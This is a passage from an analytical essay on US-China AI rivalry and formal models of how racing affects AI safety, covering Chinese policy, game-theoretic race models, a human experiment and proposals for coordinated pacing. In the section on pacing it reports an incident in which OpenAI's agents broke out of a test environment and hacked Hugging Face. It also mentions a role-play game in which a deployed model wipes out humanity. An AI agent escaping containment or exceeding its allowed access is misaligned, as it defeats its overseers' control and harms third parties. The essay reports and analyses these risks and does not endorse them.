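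Chinese companies must divide their chips between research and customers. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, handled 63 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day at the end of 2025 and 180 trillion a day by June 2026, OhmyNews reports. ByteDance can't train its next model on those chips while they are answering requests. AI Plus therefore makes it somewhat harder to reach AGI first, though customers also bring in revenue that can pay for more training.

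It's unclear how widely Chinese companies have adopted AI. The industry ministry said in December that over 30% of large industrial companies were using it. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* had reported in July that adoption in major industries already exceeded 80%, and Baidu claims that 81% of Chinese companies use agents in core production or management. These figures can't all measure the same thing. One survey might count a factory with a single AI camera on its assembly line while another might not, and officials who have to meet a 70% target have a reason to prefer the broader definition.

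Beijing has also tried to restrain some of the spending. In August 2025 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI. Asianet Newsable's *China Warns Against ‘Disorderly’ AI Race* adds that a month earlier Xi had cautioned local governments against investing too much in AI. Officials worried about the kind of waste that followed the rush into electric vehicles. The government doesn't seem to want AGI at any price, although one that did might also prefer to concentrate its money on a few companies.

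A decision about chips is more revealing. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the *Financial Times* reported. The order deprived those companies of computing power they wanted, but it was likely to bring more customers to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years would be unlikely to accept that tradeoff.

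### Open models as diplomacy

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and Xi has made this part of his foreign policy. At the Shanghai conference he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

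China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement. In *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) sees it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. He thinks China is competing over technical standards, because other countries that build on Chinese models will also adapt their software and hardware to those models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who contributed to DigiChina, is unsure whether WAICO will gain much influence, because most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations did not.

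Openness also suits a country short of chips. A developer that publishes its model's parameters doesn't have to run the model for everyone, since users supply their own computers. Zweifel-Keegan adds that outside developers who test and adapt the model do free research for its maker.

In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, compares the strategy to Mao's military strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up their strength in rural areas before taking the cities. In his comparison, the countryside stands for the developing world and independent programmers. Di wants to win as much as American hawks do, but he expects China to win by having the most users.

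The strategy has had some success. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In the week to 12 October 2026, DeepSeek handled 35% of the tokens that went through OpenRouter's 20 most-used models, and by the end of the month Chinese companies had about 69% of the tokens among the top 50, according to OhmyNews. American models still earned more money. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate China's share of the world market, because its users tend to be developers who shop around for low prices, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

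Openness may not last. Schaefer points out that bigger models cost more to train, so developers will be tempted to sell access to them rather than release them openly, and that more capable models are more dangerous to release. Press reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some of them. Arcesati can't tell whether the motive would be safety or a wish to stop know-how leaking abroad.

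### How Beijing describes Washington

China's government says the United States uses export controls to contain it. In May 2025, after Washington warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips, the commerce ministry accused the United States of "abusing export controls to suppress and contain China", according to International Business Times' *China Slams US 'Bullying' Over New Chip Warnings*. A few days earlier, the foreign ministry had said that America had "overstretched the concept of national security", Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025) reported. Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai.

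The argument resumed in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest (The Korea Times, 2026, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*).

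The accusation of containment is partly right. Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", and in 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said much the same about advanced chips. Both wanted to hold Chinese AI back, but neither said that China should stay poor, and the Trump administration has since loosened some of the chip controls. Beijing wants AI in every factory and hospital, so a limit on its AI chips looks to Chinese officials like a limit on their whole economy. Americans who think of AGI as a weapon are likely to miss this economic concern.

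China's complaints aren't always consistent. After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had done so, but also argued that distillation was common practice in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that certain countries could now use AI to find software flaws on a large scale, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

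Chinese academics are often less alarmed. Di thinks the American AI boom resembles the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, with inflated valuations and little profit outside Nvidia. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, urges the two countries to cooperate. Their governments opened a dialogue on AI in 2026.

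#### Whether the race talk has changed Chinese policy

American actions have changed Chinese policy a good deal. China responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and investing heavily in its own chipmakers, and the industry ministry still lists high-performance chips among its priorities. It's harder to find a change caused by American rhetoric alone. The 2017 plan came before most of the American talk of a race, and AI Plus made adoption central to policy in 2025, just when that talk was most intense.

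The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argued in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew about the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage but probably hadn't thought through what it implied. That may be changing, if *Qiushi* now writes about intelligence explosions. But Chinese readers could have got the idea from Chinese scientists or from the progress of the models. Like the FP Analytics report, the essay warns that alarm about American AGI could lead Beijing to move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. The American belief in a race would then have helped to cause the conflict that Americans were preparing for.

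### Whether China is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China isn't racing to AGI. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers didn't think AGI was imminent and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it. The leadership wanted AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports but had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to AGI was real, but that it was between American companies.

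Several American analysts broadly agree. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology rather than to achieve AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes an effort that covers everything from chips to applications. He thinks Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, according to *China is running multiple AI races*, a summary of his earlier work by the university UDLAP. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes Chinese officials as focused on AI use they can monitor and steer.

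In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. He also thinks Beijing has no intention of slowing down just because Americans are frightened of their own AI. China may therefore refuse to stop even if it isn't racing to AGI.

Those who doubt China's restraint have several good points. The companies that would build AGI say they want to, and the government could adopt their goal later. By then, AI Plus would have given it data centres, engineers and a better chip industry. The restraint may also result from limited resources. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that constraints on the industry, as well as official policy, have pushed Chinese developers in other directions. A developer that can't afford the largest training runs will naturally talk about efficiency.

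Military links are another reason for caution. The Cairo Review claims that all the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the armed forces. But in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist for helping China's military modernise, which the company denied. The Australian Institute of International Affairs cites a count of more than 250 state-backed AI data centres in China. Of the 856 organisations involved, 88, or about a tenth, had direct links to the military, to defence contractors or to organisations under American sanctions. The count doesn't show what the data centres are for. Eric Schmidt, who has warned about Chinese AI for years, founded one of the two groups behind it.

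A secret programme is the hardest possibility to rule out. China hides some of its AI work, and in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. But a project as large as the biggest American ones would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which China is short of, and Chinese companies would notice if the state took theirs. A smaller programme would be much easier to hide, but less likely to win the race.

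On present evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with far less money and computing power than their American rivals, and the government supports them mostly for reasons other than AGI. There is little evidence either that Beijing is racing to build AGI or that it never will, so it matters what a change in its approach would look like.

One sign of a Chinese push for AGI would be the government taking scarce chips from companies that serve customers and giving them to one or two developers for a huge training run. Another would be an official plan with a date for AGI, or a budget for research with no prospect of early use. If China's best models stopped being open, that would be weaker evidence, because companies also have commercial reasons to close them. More warnings about superintelligence in party journals would be even weaker evidence.

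A large new supply of chips, from Huawei or from looser American controls, would be the best test of what China wants, as distinct from what its chip supply allows. If most of the new chips went into factories, phones and chatbots, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would look right. If they went into training runs as large as the American ones, that would suggest a lack of chips had been the main thing holding China back. Outsiders could probably tell how large a training run was if the company released the model, since Epoch AI already estimates the compute used to train individual models.

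## Why racing could lower safety: two models and an experiment

The leading American companies would be competing with one another even if China had no interest in AGI. Many people fear that this competition leads developers to do less testing, safeguarding or safety research than they would without rivals. Competition doesn't always have this effect. Carmakers, for example, compete on safety as well as price because buyers can compare crash ratings. Competition would reduce safety in AGI development only if something about AGI put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

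Formal models are useful for working out what that might be. They show which assumptions matter, and we can then ask whether those assumptions are true of AI. They can't show how OpenAI or DeepSeek behaves, because their conclusions follow from their assumptions.

### How a close follower makes the leader reckless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Their model, which appeared in a journal in 2016, uses four quantities:

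- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI.
- The safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the winning team's AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.
- The capability gap, Δ, is the difference in capability between the best team and the second-best.

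The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. The leader has chosen a safety level s, and the follower is deciding whether to overtake.

1. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
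2. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by being less careful. Its own safety level must be just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff, since it gets 1 if its AI works and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The follower therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its lead, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

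Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leading team. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The follower would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster goes up from 60% to 80%.

The follower never overtakes in this model. The leader takes the risks, because the follower could overtake if the leader were more careful. If both teams had to choose at the same time, even lower levels of safety could be stable, down to Δ itself. But the follower would then have to take a risk that it would regret if it won, so Δ/e is the more sensible prediction.

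An enmity of 1 is extreme but not absurd, since it matches the "Better dead than Red" attitude to losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

#### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

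Adding teams makes the race closer. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), which for μ = 1 is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. On this model, the small gaps between the leading American companies are a worse sign for safety than China's longer lag. But nobody can convert a lead in months into Δ, so we can't use the formula to predict how careful any of these companies will be.

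Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information usually makes the race more dangerous. They worked out the risk for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these results for full enmity and μ = 2:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
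|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing both choose complete safety, because they expect a small cut in safety to change the result only rarely. Once they can see each other, in three-quarters of races they find that the gap between them is smaller than 1, and the leader gives up some safety to stay in front. In the remaining quarter, the leader finds that it is far ahead, but it can't become any safer because it had already chosen complete safety.

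If this is right, public rankings of AI models could make the race more dangerous by showing the leader how close its rivals are. But the result reverses under some settings. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when two teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's. When teams can't see their rivals' capability, the weak ones take the risks, and showing them that they have already lost can make them more cautious.

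*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that making capabilities public is generally safer than keeping them private. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which even a small advantage probably settles who wins. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or sharply cut their precautions if they find they are close. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust one another. The case for hiding capabilities is therefore weak unless the race is that decisive.

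Another exception is that more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

This model assumes that every precaution puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race, but some safety work also makes a product better. Customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files, so a developer that prevents this may sell more. The model fits precautions such as an extra month of testing before release much better than it fits safety work that customers would pay for.

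### Whether more competitors make it worse

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter, because everyone else stops once the first AI exists. In practice, several companies release powerful models within months of one another, and any of those models could cause harm.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models that situation. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the technology stronger, but loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everybody. If no player goes past that point, the players compete, and those with stronger technology are more likely to win.

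The player who most wants to win sets a level of recklessness that all the others match, even if they care much less about winning. The most reckless player determines the danger, so anyone who is more careful gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer. If a small advantage is very likely to decide the contest, all players drop their restrictions altogether, even if they value winning far less than they fear a catastrophe.

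But in this model, two rivals can be less safe than ten. A player's gain from being slightly more reckless is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. With many players, each will probably lose anyway, so a small advantage is less likely to change the result. A lone developer is still the safest, because it has no rivals.

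Two rivals are the worst case under Polborn's formula only if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is larger, three rivals can be worse than two. An extra rival also makes things worse if it wants to win much more than the others do, because it then sets the level for everyone.

Polborn cites the fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The American physicist Arthur Compton at first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right theory. A later hydrogen bomb test produced an explosion two and a half times as large as expected because its designers had misjudged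 one kind of lithium. AI companies face the same difficulty, because they can't weigh a risk properly if their estimate of it might be badly wrong.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

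In this model, adding firms makes the race more dangerous. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. This happens even if the industry has no more money or chips in total. A firm with no rivals can spend heavily on safety and still be first, but if a firm with nine rivals does the same, one of them will probably finish first.

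In Polborn's earlier model, everybody builds something and the results then compete, much as chatbots do today. In the later model, being first is enormously valuable. So whether another competitor adds to the danger may depend on whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and there is still little evidence that it would. Neither model gives regulators a general reason to merge AI companies or break them up.

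#### The critical market size

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms, a catastrophe becomes so likely that each firm can expect to lose, but they race anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, and nothing to the others. A catastrophe costs every firm 200, whoever causes it, and if nobody builds AGI everyone gets 0. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of firms, as in the second column:

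| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of being first | Expected value if a rival is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +40 | −40 |
| 5 | 30% | +10 | −60 |
| 10 | 40% | −20 | −80 |

With ten firms, the winner can expect to lose 20, since 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out doesn't stop the other nine, and can then expect to lose 80. The critical number of firms in this example lies between five and ten, where the chance of catastrophe passes one in three.

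Dziuda, one of the economists, gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn that their technology might be disastrous yet spend billions building it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since rules that bind every firm reduce the pressure on each to sacrifice safety. The model shows only that such warnings could be sincere. Executives who want investors to believe their product is powerful have another reason to give them.

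The argument is weaker for a firm that others follow. If a leading American company stopped, the Chinese developers that learn from it might slow down too. In that case, staying in the race would make a catastrophe more likely, and the company couldn't justify staying by saying that the race would go on regardless.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with different mathematics. It treats the decision to deploy AGI as an option that a firm can use now or keep for later. Waiting is normally worth something when the outcome is uncertain, but a rival who might deploy first destroys that value. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. Fear of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter them the way fear of nuclear retaliation is supposed to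 deter states.

The paper argues that well-designed legal liability could still deter an unsafe launch, even though nobody could sue after human extinction. The same failure of control that might kill everyone could also cause a smaller disaster, and a company can't know in advance which it would be. The prospect of paying damages for the smaller disaster therefore gives the company a reason to avoid both.

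#### Why limits on computing power could backfire

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because the firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but more dangerous when there are more firms than that. A government that limits how much computing power each firm can use might therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry and increase it in one with only a few firms.

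Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety. The economists also see merit in a publicly funded project that puts safety first. They found that a firm can sometimes benefit from a credible promise to be cautious, because its rivals slow down too. Limiting the number of firms would leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology, a drawback the model does not include.

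This advice would be hard to apply now because nobody can say whether today's industry is above or below the critical number. That number depends on what AGI is worth and how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about both.

### What people did in a simulated race

The models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI.

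In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move gained 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round. Two players who both chose Safe got 1 point each, and two who both chose Unsafe got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. When it ended, the player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, or each player got 50 if they tied.

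A winner who had made Unsafe moves risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game, while losers faced no such risk. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner's risk was this maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

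The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, starting from the second round. The table sets their behaviour beside what two players could each expect to earn over a game of average length:

| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | Both always play Unsafe | Share of moves that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
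| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when it was ruinous for both players. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, though, a pair of players did slightly better by always choosing Unsafe, so this was not a mistake. Only the other two groups faced the conflict between individual and shared interests that worries people about AI.

The prize makes a single Unsafe move very tempting. Suppose one player always chooses Safe, while the other chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on. The second player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, that player's risk of a setback is less than 7%, and they can expect about 103 points instead of 59.

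#### What the researchers expected and what they found

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. That group played Unsafe significantly more often than the others, so people didn't ignore risk entirely.

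The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis, which is done after seeing the data and is more likely to turn up patterns that are due to chance. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the opponent would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

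These figures apply to players who had just played Safe. For the same players, the statistical model the researchers registered in advance gives a weaker effect, with odds about 1.3 times as high, that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Opponents' behaviour probably mattered, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was only just significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out what players had done in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. One likely reason is that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so habitual risk-takers tend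 to be in the lead.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled how strategies might spread through a population. Some players in the model always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and others copy their opponent's last move. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but the version that fits best assumes a lot of random behaviour. The model is a plausible explanation of the results, but it is not a separate test because the researchers designed it after seeing how people played.

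#### How far the experiment bears on AI

The experiment's results suggest that people who are already in a race respond to a reckless rival by becoming more reckless. They can't establish that racing itself made anyone less safe, because every participant had a rival and a prize for coming first, and no comparison group played alone or for a shared prize.

The experiment also made the risk private, so a winner's setback didn't harm the loser. In both *Racing to the Precipice* and the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the danger is shared. Making the risk private led to an odd result in the researchers' own model. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Against someone who always plays Unsafe, this leaves a player half a step behind for the rest of the game, and the opponent wins the prize and bears the risk. If the winner of a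 race to AGI lost control of it, coming second would not protect the loser. A shared risk might make people more careful, because they could harm others, or less careful, because holding back wouldn't protect them.

Individuals playing for £2 are also poor stand-ins for companies. The experiment leaves out the lawyers, regulators and concern for reputation that could make a company more cautious, as well as the investors who may want it to hurry.

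Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments, which give somewhat more direct evidence on competition. People took greater risks when doing so could improve their ranking, when they were unlikely to win otherwise and when more of the reward went to the winner. Other studies found that the effect depended on the rules, the players' gender and whether they had won before. None of this research was about AI safety, but it makes it more believable that competition can lead people to take greater risks.

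Role-play exercises involve people who know far more about AI, but they are weaker evidence. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and companies developing AI. TIME described a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. In one turn, when human-level AI was close, no player put any resources into safety research. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and in the game's story the model wiped out humanity.

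The game's ending is not evidence about real AI, because its designers believe that advanced AI is close and probably dangerous, and wrote the rules accordingly. The players' neglect of safety is more interesting, since nothing forced them to neglect it. But this was one session, and its moderator wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong. Jake Sullivan told TIME that the Biden White House had also run exercises with officials from several departments on how an AI race might unfold, but the details are classified.

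## When rivals can slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to deliberately slow the growth of AI's capability together so that safety work can keep up. None of them wants to slow down alone. He was worried by how much AI was speeding up its own development, and by a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

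Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check its safety practices, report incidents and see whether its training fits the goal of slowing down.
2. Developers in democratic countries work with their governments on common safety standards that limit unchecked progress.
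3. Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei admits that it would be difficult to verify whether those governments were complying, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

Two months earlier, in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had made a similar request. They signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked for the means to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown.

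Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's essay, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. President Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

The executives gave up little by agreeing. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed only to the first step, which lets inspectors in but doesn't slow anything down.

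### When slowing down pays

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes one decision about safety and cannot change it. Real companies can watch their rivals for years and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked whether this ability would be enough to make profit-seeking companies limit their pace without government help.

Their model has two firms. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. If g is 0.5, safety advances half as fast as a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster, and that risk may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

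A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β per period. If both keep to the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, at the price of a constant chance of losing everything. A steady risk of disaster reduces the value of future profits just as a higher interest rate would, so we can set one against the other. Joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

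effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant risk per period that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real risk, which may rise over time. With invented numbers, if g is 0.5, α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the firms do better by pacing when the effective hazard is at least 0.05, or roughly a one-in-twenty chance of disaster per period.

That isn't enough to make pacing stable, because neither firm can choose for both. Suppose the two are level and only one slows down. The other now sets the frontier, so the danger is the same as before, and the slower firm has lost ground for nothing. A firm that is ahead can at least reduce the danger by slowing, but if its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example. It gets nothing back from the rival's restraint, because there isn't any. Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs give three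 regions:

| Effective hazard per period | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, each firm wants to do whatever the other is doing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. For each unit of its present profit, the firm can expect 0.3448 if it races immediately and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms in a race they would rather avoid.

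Greater danger makes cooperation easier here, because firms that fear for their own survival need less persuading. Faster safety research also helps, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. Firms that start slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but firms that start far above it race on, because waiting would take too long and they would be in danger the whole time. An agreement to pace would therefore have to come before capability got far ahead of safety.

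Both firms in the model can see the threshold, but real developers can't, so two companies that had agreed to stop there could disagree in good faith about where it was. The company that placed it higher would seem to the other to be cheating. They could instead agree on a test. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when any one model fails. The companies would still have to agree on what counts as failing, but they could do so before anyone knew whose model would fail first.

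### Progress that rivals can't see

Firms that slow down together rely on the threat that if one speeds up, the other will too, leaving both worse off. The threat works only if cheating is discovered, and discovery may be delayed because AI companies often use a model internally for some time before they release it.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead before its rival finds out, and keeps it even if the rival then races too. With a delay of L periods, the lead is L(1 − g).

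Suppose the hazard in the example above is 0.10 per period, which is in the middle region, and firms discount future profits by 20% per period. Joint pacing is then worth about 6.7 periods of present profit, and joint racing is worth 5. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, cheating is worth slightly less than pacing if it takes four periods to detect, so the agreement holds, but about 7.0 if it takes five, so the agreement fails. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold however long detection takes, because racing would put the firm itself in too much danger.

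This is a good argument for Amodei's first step. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators inside a company, who could report a jump in capability long before the public saw the model. Armstrong and colleagues found that seeing rivals' capability usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model chose only once and had no agreement to protect. The evaluators' findings would also have to reach the other companies, because telling only the company's own board wouldn't shorten the delay.

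Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made a similar argument without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which each company gains by neglecting something they all need. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain more by cooperating and all lose more when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little when it cooperates and others don't, and if it gains little by cheating. Outside evaluators could build trust and reduce the gains from cheating, but they would not reduce the losses of a company that kept its promise while a rival openly broke its own.

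### One careful company or a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a single cautious company with a rule that binds everyone. In its model, three companies go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival makes a company 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it. A catastrophe at any of the three wipes out all of them.

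The three companies go faster than they would choose to as a group, for two reasons. Each counts its own losses from a catastrophe but ignores the losses of the other two. Speeding up also improves a company's chance of winning the prize at the others' expense, although nobody's chances improve if all three speed up equally.

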